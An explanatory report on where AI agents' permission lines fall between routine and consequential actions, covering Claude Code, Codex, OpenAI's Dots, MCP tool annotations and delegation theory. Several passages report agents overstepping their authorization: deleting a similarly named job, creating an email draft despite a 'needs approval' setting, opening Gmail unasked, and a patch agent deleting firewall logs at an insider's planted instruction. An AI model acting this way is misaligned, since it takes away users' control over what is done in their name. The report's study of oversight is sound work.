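# Can the Line Between Routine and Consequential Tasks Hold for Deployed AI Agents?

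## Routine and consequential tasks, and how an agent gets permission to act

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task, such as sorting a mailbox, repairing a program or booking a trip, by choosing its own steps and taking actions through software tools. Its deployer, the person or organisation that puts it to work, has to decide which actions it may take alone and which need a check first. Deployers usually do this by dividing tasks into routine and consequential ones. They leave routine tasks to the agent because they expect these to need no important judgment and to do little harm if they go wrong. They require a check, by a person or some other means, on consequential tasks, where a wrong choice causes serious or lasting harm or settles something a person should have decided. It is an open question whether this division holds in daily use, on tasks nobody wrote out step by step.

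Deployers need to decide when an agent must ask permission, because neither always asking nor never asking works. An agent that asks about every action saves its user little effort, and people soon click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of the company's coding agent, calls this approval fatigue. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, warns of the same problem under the name alarm fatigue. An agent that never asks saves the most effort, but then the model decides what to delete, whom to pay and what to tell a customer.

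Official advice differs on which tasks to give agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends them to product teams for work that needs nuanced judgment or has many exceptions, such as approving refunds, and adds that ordinary rule-based software may be enough for the rest. A deployer can follow both only by giving agents tasks that need judgment but carry little risk, such as deciding whether to refund a ten-dollar order.

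### From a task to a series of tool calls

OpenAI describes an agent as a model with tools and instructions that runs in a loop. The model receives the instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then requests a tool call, an action such as running a command, sending an email or deleting a file. The software carries out the call and returns the result. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, an error stops the run, or the run reaches its turn limit. Some tools only fetch information, for example by searching the web or reading a PDF, while others change something, such as a customer's record. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a deployer connect an agent to other software without building each connection from scratch.

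People give agents tasks, but most permission systems govern tool calls. Nobody lists these calls in advance, because the model chooses each one after receiving the result of the last.

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm tells an agent to "file this month's invoices". The folder holds forty PDFs. The agent opens each one, reads the supplier, date and amount, renames the file to match and moves it to the supplier's folder. That takes about 120 tool calls, and a question about any of them would annoy the bookkeeper. Then the agent finds two nearly identical invoices from the same supplier, for the same amount but with different purchase order numbers. One is probably a corrected copy of the other. Keeping both risks a double payment, so the agent must decide whether to delete one, and which. Another invoice has "settled, thanks" typed at the bottom, and the agent must decide whether to mark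 it as paid in the firm's ledger.

The instruction covers neither choice. Filing might include deleting duplicates and updating the ledger, or it might only mean putting files in folders. The bookkeeper may well not have thought about it.

### Harm, reversibility, authorization and judgment

When people ask whether an action is consequential, they tend to conflate four questions: how much harm it can do, whether anyone can undo it, whether anyone authorized it, and whether it needs judgment. How the invoice agent's options compare depends on which of these is being asked.

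| Possible action | Harm if wrong | Reversible? | Authorized? | Needs judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename and move a file | Slight | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Delete one near-duplicate | Slight, or a wrong payment | Only with a backup | Unclear | Yes: which copy is valid |
| Mark an invoice as paid | The supplier may go unpaid | Yes, if someone notices in time | Doubtful | Yes: whether the note proves payment |
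| Email the supplier to ask | Slight embarrassment | No | Probably not | A little |

The last row is there because the cautious-looking move is the one that nobody can take back.

The harm an action causes depends more on its circumstances than on the kind of action it is. Deleting a redundant copy of an invoice hurts nobody, but if the deleted copy was the corrected one, the firm could end up paying against the wrong order. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of conversations with an AI assistant, rates how critical a task is by its irreversibility, its visibility to outsiders and its impact, and assigns it to one of four tiers. A single tier is useful for counting tasks, but someone setting permissions also needs to know which of these factors put a task there, because a backup can reverse a deletion but not an email that a customer has already read.

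An action is reversible if someone can fully undo its effects without too much expense or effort. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. In the invoice example, the firm can easily undo a deletion if it keeps backups but not otherwise, and the agent may have no way to find out whether it does. A wrongly ticked "paid" box takes one click to untick, but that no longer puts things right if nobody notices the mistake until the due date has passed and the supplier has added a late fee.

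Authorization is what the user or deployer has allowed, expressly or by clear implication, not everything the agent is technically able to do. Anthropic gives the example of a user who told an agent "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had asked for a cancellation, but the agent chose which job to cancel, and that job could have belonged to someone else. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, an agent that installs security patches also deletes the firewall logs, because a malicious insider adds that instruction to the request and the agent's access happens to allow it.

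Whether an action is authorized is a separate question from whether it causes harm. If a bookkeeper tells an agent to "delete the older one," the deletion is authorized even if it turns out badly. An agent looking for a missing invoice may read through the personnel folder without permission and harm nobody.

An action needs judgment when neither the instructions nor the plain facts settle it, and someone has to weigh evidence or preferences. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, includes two such tasks that its designers classed as reversible. In one, the agent compares three internship offers on salary, commute, remote flexibility and project opportunities. In the other, it fits several obligations into a two-day schedule. The schedule is also low-stakes, but some obligations have to take priority over others, and the student may want to decide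 which.

Schemes for granting permission do not always cover all four. Tomašev and colleagues list criticality, reversibility and subjectivity separately among eleven characteristics of a task, but they use only low criticality and high reversibility to identify the routine, low-stakes tasks for which they would give agents standing permission. The student's schedule meets both criteria. OpenAI's guide suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk by factors such as whether it can change data, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. These factors are useful for assessing a tool, but a deployer cannot use them to determine whether a particular choice belonged to the user.

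### Ways of holding the line

Deployers have five main means of keeping an agent on the right side of the line, and they can combine them.

A permission prompt asks a person to allow or deny an action before it runs. A standing rule sets in advance how the agent must handle a kind of action, such as always allowing renaming, asking before deleting, or never opening the payroll folder. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of permission systems for agents, describes some that copy the mobile phone's choice of "always", "once" or "never" and others that let users write detailed conditions or program code. An automated reviewer is a model or program that decides, in place of a person, whether an action may run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now uses one by default on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

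A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent's actions cannot affect anything outside. The invoice agent could work on a copy of the folder, and the bookkeeper could check the result before replacing the original. Limits on tools and credentials go further by preventing an action altogether. An agent without the ledger password, for example, cannot mark anything as paid. An agent should have only the access its task requires, a rule security specialists call least privilege.

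Sandboxes and withheld passwords work without anyone having to spot a consequential action when it comes up, but they also reduce the agent's usefulness the most. Anthropic's engineers note that each new capability in a sandbox needs configuring, and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. For example, an agent confined to a sealed copy of the firm's files cannot write to a supplier. Permission prompts, rules and reviewers let the agent do more, but each works only if the right actions trigger it.

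Guidance differs on how much an agent should decide for itself when to seek approval. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduces a revised description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives the model a larger role. It calls for good judgment, within human oversight, in situations that the instructions do not address. A deployer can want both, as the invoice example suggests. A rule that the agent must ask before deleting protects the near-duplicates without relying on the agent's judgment. Ticking the paid box is harder to catch because it is an ordinary change to a record. If no rule mentions it, only the agent's judgment can stop it from changing the ledger because of the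 typed note.

### Five roles for the user

How much the user takes part in an agent's work is also a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without user involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the user's role.

An operator stays in charge and calls on the agent for help. For example, the bookkeeper files the invoices and the agent suggests file names. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over any part of it. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and does the work, so the bookkeeper might explain how the firm treats duplicates. The agent contacts an approver only when it cannot continue alone, for instance because it needs a password or a signature on a consequential action. An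 observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The essay's main argument is that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. A deployer therefore does not have to step back from approver to observer just because the model improves, though they may well be tempted to.

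The line between routine and consequential tasks matters most when the user is an approver. An operator sees the work as it happens, and an observer approves nothing, but an approver relies on the agent, or on the rules around it, to correctly select which actions need approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists as an open question how an agent can reliably determine when to seek approval, since it may be hard to tell which actions are consequential.

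### Three questions that evidence can test

To state the line in advance, a deployer has to write it down, in words or in code, before the agent starts and before anyone knows which tool calls the task will produce. Michael and Roesner illustrate the difficulty with a rule that stops an agent from sending passport details to any website except those of recognised airlines. The rule is too strict for a traveller who books through a specialist agency and too lenient for one who never wants the agent to share a passport. If the right line depends on the user and the setting, a company that writes one rule for all its customers will draw the line in the wrong place for some of them.

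The line between routine and consequential tasks depends on whether whoever applies it can recognise a consequential action when it comes up. "Ask me before doing anything important" is an easy instruction to give, but someone still has to decide which actions are important. Depending on the product, that is a person reading a prompt, an automated reviewer or the agent itself. Each can make two kinds of error. For an automated reviewer, researchers measure the share of dangerous actions it lets through (its false-negative rate) and the share of harmless actions it blocks (its false-positive rate). Nobody should expect both rates to be zero. A line that misses a few bad actions can still hold well enough for filing invoices, provided the misses do little harm, but the same miss rate could be intolerable for an agent that issues payments.

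Both an agent and its users can move the line after the deployer sets it. Overreach, which several papers call overeager behaviour, is when an agent acts beyond its authorization while pursuing the user's own goal. Permission widening is when users gradually loosen an agent's limits. The term "scope creep" covers both, although the Australian Cyber Security Centre uses it more narrowly, for access rights that exceed what the agent's job needs. In one of the centre's hypothetical scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output, and an attacker who breaks into a minor tool then gains the power to approve payments.

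After three months of confirming deletions that were all correct, a bookkeeper might click "always allow". In the fourth month, the agent could then delete the wrong invoice without confirmation.

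## Where products put the line: permission rules and tool policies

Clicking "always allow" changes one rule for one user, while a product's default rules apply to everyone who never opens the settings. The defaults therefore show which tasks the company expects to be routine. Anthropic publishes Claude Code's default rules in unusual detail and rewrote them several times during 2026.

### Claude Code's modes and tiers

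A permission mode sets what Claude Code may do in a session without asking. Anthropic's reference page *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes.

| Mode | What runs without a question | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Sensitive work |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing and common file commands, including deletion, inside the working folder | Code the user is already reviewing |
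| Plan | Reading, plus commands that an automated reviewer approves | Exploring a project before changing it |
| Auto | Everything the automated reviewer does not block | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Only pre-approved actions; the rest fail | Locked-down scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Isolated containers and virtual machines |

Even in bypass mode, Claude Code stops to ask the user when the user has written a rule to ask about that action, when an outside tool requires the user's own answer, or when a command would delete something critical, such as the entire home folder.

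Claude Code's default permission mode changed quickly. Anthropic's March 24 launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), describes a default under which Claude Code asked before every file write and command. On August 14 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, checked the company's documentation on November 12 and found that auto mode was the built-in default on every plan. The exceptions are automated runs with nobody there to answer, organisations that use a special configuration for US health-privacy law, and sessions where someone has switched auto mode off.

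Anthropic justifies the change with tests in which the reviewer stopped more dangerous commands than people did. It still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers.

In auto mode, most actions run without going to the reviewer. Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers. Tools that only read, such as file search, always run because they cannot change anything. Edits inside the project folder also run without review. The user can inspect them afterwards through version control (software that records changes to files), and checking each one would slow down ordinary coding. Everything else goes to the reviewer, because Anthropic considers only these actions to have "real downside potential". They include shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, calls to outside tools and file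 operations beyond the project folder.

These reasons cover reversibility better than privacy or authorization. Reading changes nothing, but it can still go beyond what the user allowed. By September 2026, Anthropic had partly covered this case. The first time Claude uses its file tools to read outside the working folder in auto mode, it asks whether to keep allowing such reads.

Version control also protects less than it may seem to. Soldani points out that Git, the usual version control program, does not cover files that nobody has told it to track. Claude Code's checkpoints fill part of the gap by letting the user undo edits made with its file tools, but they do not cover files changed only by shell commands.

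The reviewer works from a list of forbidden effects. An early version had more than twenty rules, which covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, wrongly trusting outside code or services, skipping a review, and disrupting other people's work. By September the list also covered merging code that no person had approved, switching a feature on or off for live users, and disabling a test that guards security.

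At least one revision loosened the rules. At first, auto mode blocked Claude from sending code directly to the main branch, the shared version a team builds on. It now lets Claude send code to any branch of its current project, including the main one, unless another rule blocks it, such as the rule against publishing secrets. The revisions suggest that Anthropic is working out where to put the line through use as much as in advance.

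Some rules depend on who created a resource and on what the user has said. Claude may delete a computing job it started earlier in the same session, but not a database it did not create, unless the user named that database. If a user types "don't push", the reviewer treats this as a ban until the user lifts it. Because the ban exists only in the conversation, it can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a deny rule instead.

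### OpenAI's coding and personal agents

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a boundary than on a list of actions. According to OpenAI, a sandbox limits what Codex can touch, typically to the current project folder, and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. Under the "on-request" policy, Codex works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it, for instance to use the network. Under "never", it does not ask at all. The May 2026 documentation also listed a stricter policy that made Codex ask before running any command outside a trusted set.

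Users can pass approval requests at the sandbox boundary to a second agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a middle way between frequent human approval and full access with little oversight. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that the sandbox stays the same and only the approver changes. The reviewer is meant to block much the same actions as Anthropic's reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords, weakening security in broad or lasting ways, and taking destructive actions that risk irreversible damage. Requests to operate another app on the computer still go to the user.

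In May 2026, both Codex and Claude Code still sent their questions to the user by default. Claude Code has since made the reviewer its default.

OpenAI's rules for its own staff are stricter than the product requires. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a policy that permits only the sandboxed modes. Codex may reach the internet addresses its work normally needs, but it must get approval for unfamiliar ones. The published settings send eligible approval requests to the reviewing agent instead of a person.

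A boundary around a project folder does little to limit an agent that shops or books on the web, because the agent works on other people's sites. For these agents, OpenAI lists when the user must step in. *Introducing Operator*, the January 2025 announcement of its browser agent, gives an early version of the list. Users had to take over to enter passwords or card details. Operator had to ask before it placed an order or sent an email, and it needed close supervision on email and financial sites. OpenAI also trained it to decline banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as one on a job application. The rule on high-stakes decisions is unusual among product rules because it restricts the judgment itself rather than the action that follows.

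OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* describes the same approach in a later agent. The agent asks for confirmation of "high-impact actions", refuses some tasks and has a mode that requires supervision on certain sites.

Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI opened to more subscribers on December 2, 2026, handle ongoing tasks such as watching an internet bill. They can now sign in to websites through a password manager, and users must approve purchases (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). The Chinese news report *OpenAI把主动型个人助理Dots推向ChatGPT Plus用户，可盯账单降价并在授权后付款* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that users must also approve sign-ins. For each payment, it says, the user checks the item, the total and the card, then confirms by face or fingerprint. The payment network issues substitute card details, so neither the shop nor the agent receives the real number.

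Users had to sign in themselves with OpenAI's Operator, whereas with Dots they only approve the sign-in. OpenAI still requires confirmation for every purchase.

Other kinds of action are less clear. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 after the user buys it. The agent checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request "once you approve". In another example, the agent spots a clash at a volunteer event and helps rearrange shifts, with no mention of approval. The agent may well ask there too, but a changed shift could matter more to a volunteer than the refund does to the buyer.

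### Google, Microsoft and the wider market

Google's December 2025 post, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, gives a similar list for Chrome's agent. The agent asks before opening certain sensitive sites (such as banking or medical ones), signing in with a saved password, completing a purchase, or sending a message.

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the information companies had published on 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. They found that three command-line agents ask before sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands, while four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, works on its own once started. ChatGPT Agent needs the user's input before it checks out a shopping basket, but according to the Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, it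 can sometimes continue without feedback.

Business platforms put the line at setup, when people make the important choices about triggers, permitted actions and safeguards. On six of them, including Google's Gemini Enterprise and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, an agent can then start work when an email arrives or a database changes and finish with no person involved. HubSpot's agents require approval by default, but those that start automatically can run in the background without it. As a result, an unusual case may arrive when nobody at the firm is watching.

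The Index records what is documented about the agents. Staufer and colleagues did not test how the agents behave, and they found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety. An agent without a documented approval step may therefore still have one.

### Settings and actual behaviour

In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tried out the settings of five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent), ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. They found that the products tended either to prompt users for permission often or to rely on an automated reviewer that users could barely inspect or control.

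Whether ChatGPT asked for approval could depend on the mode, even when the data was equally private. In chat mode, it asked for approval of every action that fell under a permission setting, with no way to approve in advance. In agent mode, which controls a remote browser, the researchers could not set permissions at all, and the agent opened Gmail without asking.

The researchers set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking, and the software had marked that call as not needing approval. Claude's explanation was that it had inferred permission from the request. A draft is easy to delete and the inference may have been right, but the user had chosen to be asked. The only way to prevent such exceptions was to block the tool entirely. In Cowork, the researchers found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder once a user had granted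 it, and an old session still had access when they reopened it.

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from academic papers. They looked for three qualities: little work for the user, rules with a formal basis, and enforcement by ordinary code that gives the same answer each time. Each system had at least one of these, but none fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, whereas most of the commercial products did. Users need this option to undo an "always allow" they clicked by mistake.

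### Labels on outside tools

Twenty of the 30 agents in the Index support MCP, so outside developers make many of the tools these agents can call. The protocol lets a tool's developer attach annotations, which are hints about the tool's effects. The 2025 versions of the specification define four of these hints.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
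| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite, not only add | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool may deal with outside parties, such as websites | True |

The hints about destruction and repetition matter only for tools that can change something. Software that follows the cautious defaults assumes an unlabelled tool can destroy data, reach the outside world and do further harm if the agent calls it twice.

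A tool's developer writes these annotations, and nothing in the protocol verifies them. A careless or malicious developer could mark a tool that deletes email as read-only. An agent that runs read-only tools without asking the user would then delete email without permission. The specification therefore requires agent software to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

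A tool label is safer to accept if it can only add a permission prompt. Anthropic has such a label, which lets a developer make Claude Code ask the user even when an allow rule covers the tool. A dishonest developer gains nothing by adding the label, but can leave it off.

Even accurate labels have limits, because they describe a tool rather than a particular call. A tool that updates ledger records has the same labels whether the agent uses it to correct a supplier's address or to mark an invoice as paid.

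### Principles for cases without a rule

In 2023 an OpenAI paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, proposed limiting what agents may do and having humans approve some of their actions. Companies have since written broader principles for situations that no setting covers. OpenAI's revised Model Spec of October 2026 puts faithfulness to human intent first. OpenAI's models should serve what people value, within boundaries that OpenAI sets and under human oversight, and treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value.

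Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's September 2026 article *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Microsoft's provision is clear when a rule blocks an action the agent is trying to take, but it is less helpful when no rule exists. OpenAI's principle applies in that case too, but the agent still has to work out what the user would want.

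### A deployer's own rule

Deployers can write narrower rules than a company that serves every kind of customer. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web platform where scientists use coding agents to build and run workflows, sets of linked computing jobs, on shared machines. An agent may read freely and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because changing certain files there could alter the agent's own permissions.

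Submitting a workflow always requires approval, even if the user has turned off approval requests for routine commands. This is a sensible place to ask because until then the agent has mostly changed files in the user's own project, whereas a submission uses shared computers under the user's name. A single submission can also include many jobs. When an agent repaired a failed workflow for reconstructing images of a black hole, the successful run had 55.

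The platform's designers distinguish three levels of autonomy. At "assist" the agent only proposes changes, at "approve" it works under the rules above, and at "autopilot" it acts without confirmation. They use "approve" by default and have not moved any kind of action to "autopilot", because they want evidence first. They plan to learn from failed runs by asking users whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem, but they have not yet collected any answers for evaluation.

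### What each kind of rule misses

Most of these rules depend on one of five features of an action. Each feature is fairly easy for software to check but leaves something out.

| Feature | Example of a rule | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Claude Code may search files unasked | What the agent finds, and what a broad tool does on a given occasion |
| Location | A Pegasus agent may edit the workflow folder | Whether the file is the only copy, or who relies on it |
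| Type of effect | Auto mode blocks the irreversible destruction of older files | Harm from an ordinary edit that nobody notices in time |
| Recipient | OpenAI's internal rules for Codex require approval for unfamiliar internet addresses | A wrong or unwanted message to a familiar recipient |
| Money | A Dots user confirms each purchase | Costs that arise without a payment, such as a promise or a missed deadline |

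Companies close some of these gaps by combining features. For example, before Claude sends code to a repository, auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same command can be routine or a leak depending on where the code goes. Such combinations are well suited to detecting leaks, mass deletions and unwanted purchases, which have recognisable signs in a command or payment request.

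These rules work much less well for the unpaid supplier. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent is allowed to use the ledger tool and marks the invoice as paid because of the typed "settled, thanks". It uses a permitted tool in the right place to make an ordinary, reversible edit. It sends nothing to anyone and spends no money, so none of the five kinds of rule would make it ask first.

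## Theory: whether stakes can be known before an agent acts

Work in computer science, economics and public administration suggests that a deployer often cannot know what is at stake until the agent acts, or even later. That is harder to fix than a missing rule, which may be the only reason today's products miss the unpaid supplier. This work doesn't rule out a fixed line, but it does affect where the line should go.

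### The same command can do different things

Developers type "make clean" to remove files that a computer generated while building a program and can generate again. A project file called a Makefile determines what the command deletes. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, compare two projects in which a user asks an agent to clear out the build files and rebuild. The Makefile deletes only the build folder in one project, but deletes the source code and the project's recorded history in the other. The agent proposes the same command both times, so a reviewer who sees only the command cannot tell the two cases apart.

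A file edit is easier to judge than a shell command because the request contains the change itself. A shell command can start a script that starts another program, and none of this appears in the text of the command. Even a reviewer who knows the effects needs to know the task, since one user may want a deletion that would ruin another user's work.

A careful reviewer could open the Makefile and find the dangerous line, but reading code is not always enough to tell what it will do. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns yes-or-no questions about what programs do, such as "Does it ever delete the source folder?" If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no checking program can answer correctly for all of them.

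A perfect checker for the source-folder question cannot exist, because it could also be used to tell whether any given program ever finishes. To test a program, someone could seal it off so that it cannot touch the folder, then add a final instruction to delete the folder. The combined program deletes the folder only if the original program finishes, so the checker would reveal whether it does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case.

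*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) credits Alfonseca and colleagues with applying this construction to harmful actions. It proves that any gatekeeper of AI agents that uses a finite set of rules and never certifies a harmful program must leave some safe programs uncertified. Running a program can reveal harm but can't rule out future harm, however many times it is run.

*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example that no analysis can decide, for every possible program, whether a customer service agent "stays within its refund limit". *The Two Boundaries* (2026) explains that this result applies when a deployer gives an agent a general-purpose programming language and then tries to control it by analysing the programs it writes. That describes a coding agent with a command line, but not an agent that can issue refunds only through a form. A form that rejects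 any amount over $50 enforces the limit without anyone having to predict what the agent will do.

### Checks that do not need perfect prediction

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is always right, but a checker can still err only on the side of caution, for example by stopping every command that runs code it cannot analyse. It might then stop both the harmful and the harmless "make clean", and the user with the harmless project would have to answer a needless question. The theorem does not show how often this would happen in ordinary work, where many Makefiles are short enough to read in full.

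Checking each tool call before it runs is also easier than checking a whole program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* cites a result by Ray on which policies such a gate can enforce. Roughly, the gate must be able to recognise from the calls so far that the agent has not broken the policy. For example, it can enforce "Never contact an outside address after opening the payroll folder" if it keeps a record of what the agent has opened.

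Another option is to run the command in a sandbox and look at the result. Wu and colleagues' system, CAPER, does this and restores the earlier state if an automated reviewer objects. A trial run would expose the dangerous Makefile. However, restoring the sandbox cannot recall a password that a program has already sent out, so the trial must run without an open network connection. The same tool may also behave differently next time because of the date, chance or code that tries to detect the sandbox.

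### Small risks over many steps

An action can be safe enough on its own and still be part of a dangerous series. Suppose each step in a task has a 0.1% chance of a serious error, independently of the others. The chance of at least one serious error is then 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%, over 200 steps, and about 63% over 1,000 steps. To keep the risk below 1% for a 200-step task, the deployer would need an error rate of about one in 20,000 per step.

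Errors tend to cluster. An agent that misreads an instruction may make the same mistake ten times in one task and none in the next fifty. Clustering leaves the average at one serious error for every five tasks, but fewer than 18% of tasks then contain an error, and the affected tasks contain several.

Risk also varies between steps. Most of the invoice agent's 120 or so tool calls only read, rename or move a file. A check on the few that delete something or change the ledger could remove most of the danger. This favours drawing a line, if the dangerous calls are easy to identify.

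Rules that apply to one action at a time cannot stop small losses from adding up, but a limit on the total can. An agent allowed to approve refunds of up to $10 could approve 500 refunds of $10 in an afternoon and cost a shop $5,000. A daily cap of $200 would stop it after 20. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend several layers of limits for actions that are safe individually but dangerous together. These include a sandbox, restrictions on files and network access, and limits on how often an agent may call a service and how much it may spend. They add that tighter limits also make the agent less capable.

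Caps work for things software can count, such as dollars, emails and deleted files, but do not help when ten small edits together change the meaning of a contract.

### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Economists and legal scholars have long studied a similar problem. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people rarely manage to write one. They cannot imagine every situation, describing them all costs too much, and a court may be unable to verify some of the facts. For example, a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

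Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote about reward functions, the scoring rules designers use to train AI systems, but instructions to an agent have the same kind of gaps. For example, "File this month's invoices" does not cover duplicates.

People leave some gaps in contracts on purpose. If both sides expect to learn more later, it can be better to leave a term open and renegotiate than to settle it early with poor information. A permission prompt similarly lets the bookkeeper decide about duplicates after seeing them, but only if someone notices that the question has come up.

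Incomplete contracts work reasonably well between people because shared norms fill many of the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine hiring someone to carry boxes across a room where a vase is in the way. The contract does not mention the vase, but the worker walks around it because breaking a vase could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or guilt. A robot whose reward depends only on moving boxes would ignore the vase. If an agent could draw on the same norms as the worker, its deployer would not need to write a rule for every object in the room.

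Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's vase example is a better argument for good judgment than for a fixed line. In their variations, the boxes might contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, or the vase might be sacred to those patients. The right choice changes each time, although the contract stays the same. Shared norms are also less useful for private preferences. Hardly anyone wants a broken vase, but firms differ on whether to keep an invoice that the supplier has corrected.

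### Formal and real authority

One remedy for gaps in instructions is to have a person approve whatever the instructions do not cover. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) shows how this can fail even when everyone behaves sensibly. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager may have the right to reject any proposal, but if a subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, the manager usually does best to accept.

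In their model, the manager becomes informed enough to choose alone with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. An informed manager picks the option that is best for the manager, while an uninformed one approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends. The subordinate therefore makes the real decision with probability (1 − E) × e.

Suppose an AI agent is well informed 95% of the time. If its user studies nine requests in ten, the agent in effect makes about 10% of the decisions. If the user has time to study only one in ten, the agent makes about 86%, even though its permissions are the same.

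How much the manager loses by approving without reading depends on how closely the two sides' aims match. If the manager's preferred option is worth B, the subordinate's preferred option is worth α × B to the manager on average, where α is at most 1. The manager's expected payoff, before any deduction for the manager's effort, is E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B. When α is close to 1, the manager loses little. An agent whose aims nearly always match its user's is therefore fairly safe to approve without reading, but the user is then unlikely to catch the exceptions.

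The more subordinates a manager has, the less attention each proposal gets. Aghion and Tirole find that some overload is always optimal for companies because employees put more effort into finding good projects when they expect less interference. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a similar effect could matter for future AI systems that act strategically, though they consider this more speculative. But an invoice agent would not obviously work harder when nobody reads its requests, so its deployer may lose control without gaining anything.

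The natural response to overload is to ask for approval less often, which requires deciding which actions need it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, managers should delegate decisions that matter relatively little to them. Aghion and Tirole also describe "contingent delegation", under which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the manager can reverse the decision later, at some loss. The manager then intervenes only if the mistake is serious enough to justify that loss.

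### Discretion moves to the designer

Written rules can take decisions away from an overloaded approver, but writing them requires judgment. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how decisions moved from officials to a computer at the Dutch agency for student grants. Before computers arrived in the mid-1960s, officials had great freedom in each case. A department head who saw a student arrive by car might conclude that the student could pay for his own education. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, a person assessed an application only if the student formally objected.

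Much of the officials' discretion had passed to the system's designers, who defined vague terms and turned the law into decision trees. Each of their choices affected every student in the same position. An administrative court rejected the designers' interpretation of the rules on travel expenses.

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that software decided 77% of Dutch child benefit cases in 2014 and decides about 90% of the country's 11 million annual tax returns. Officials handle the rest, but preset rules select which tax returns they see. Permission prompts work in a similar way, since whoever writes the trigger for a prompt also decides which actions an agent can take without asking the user.

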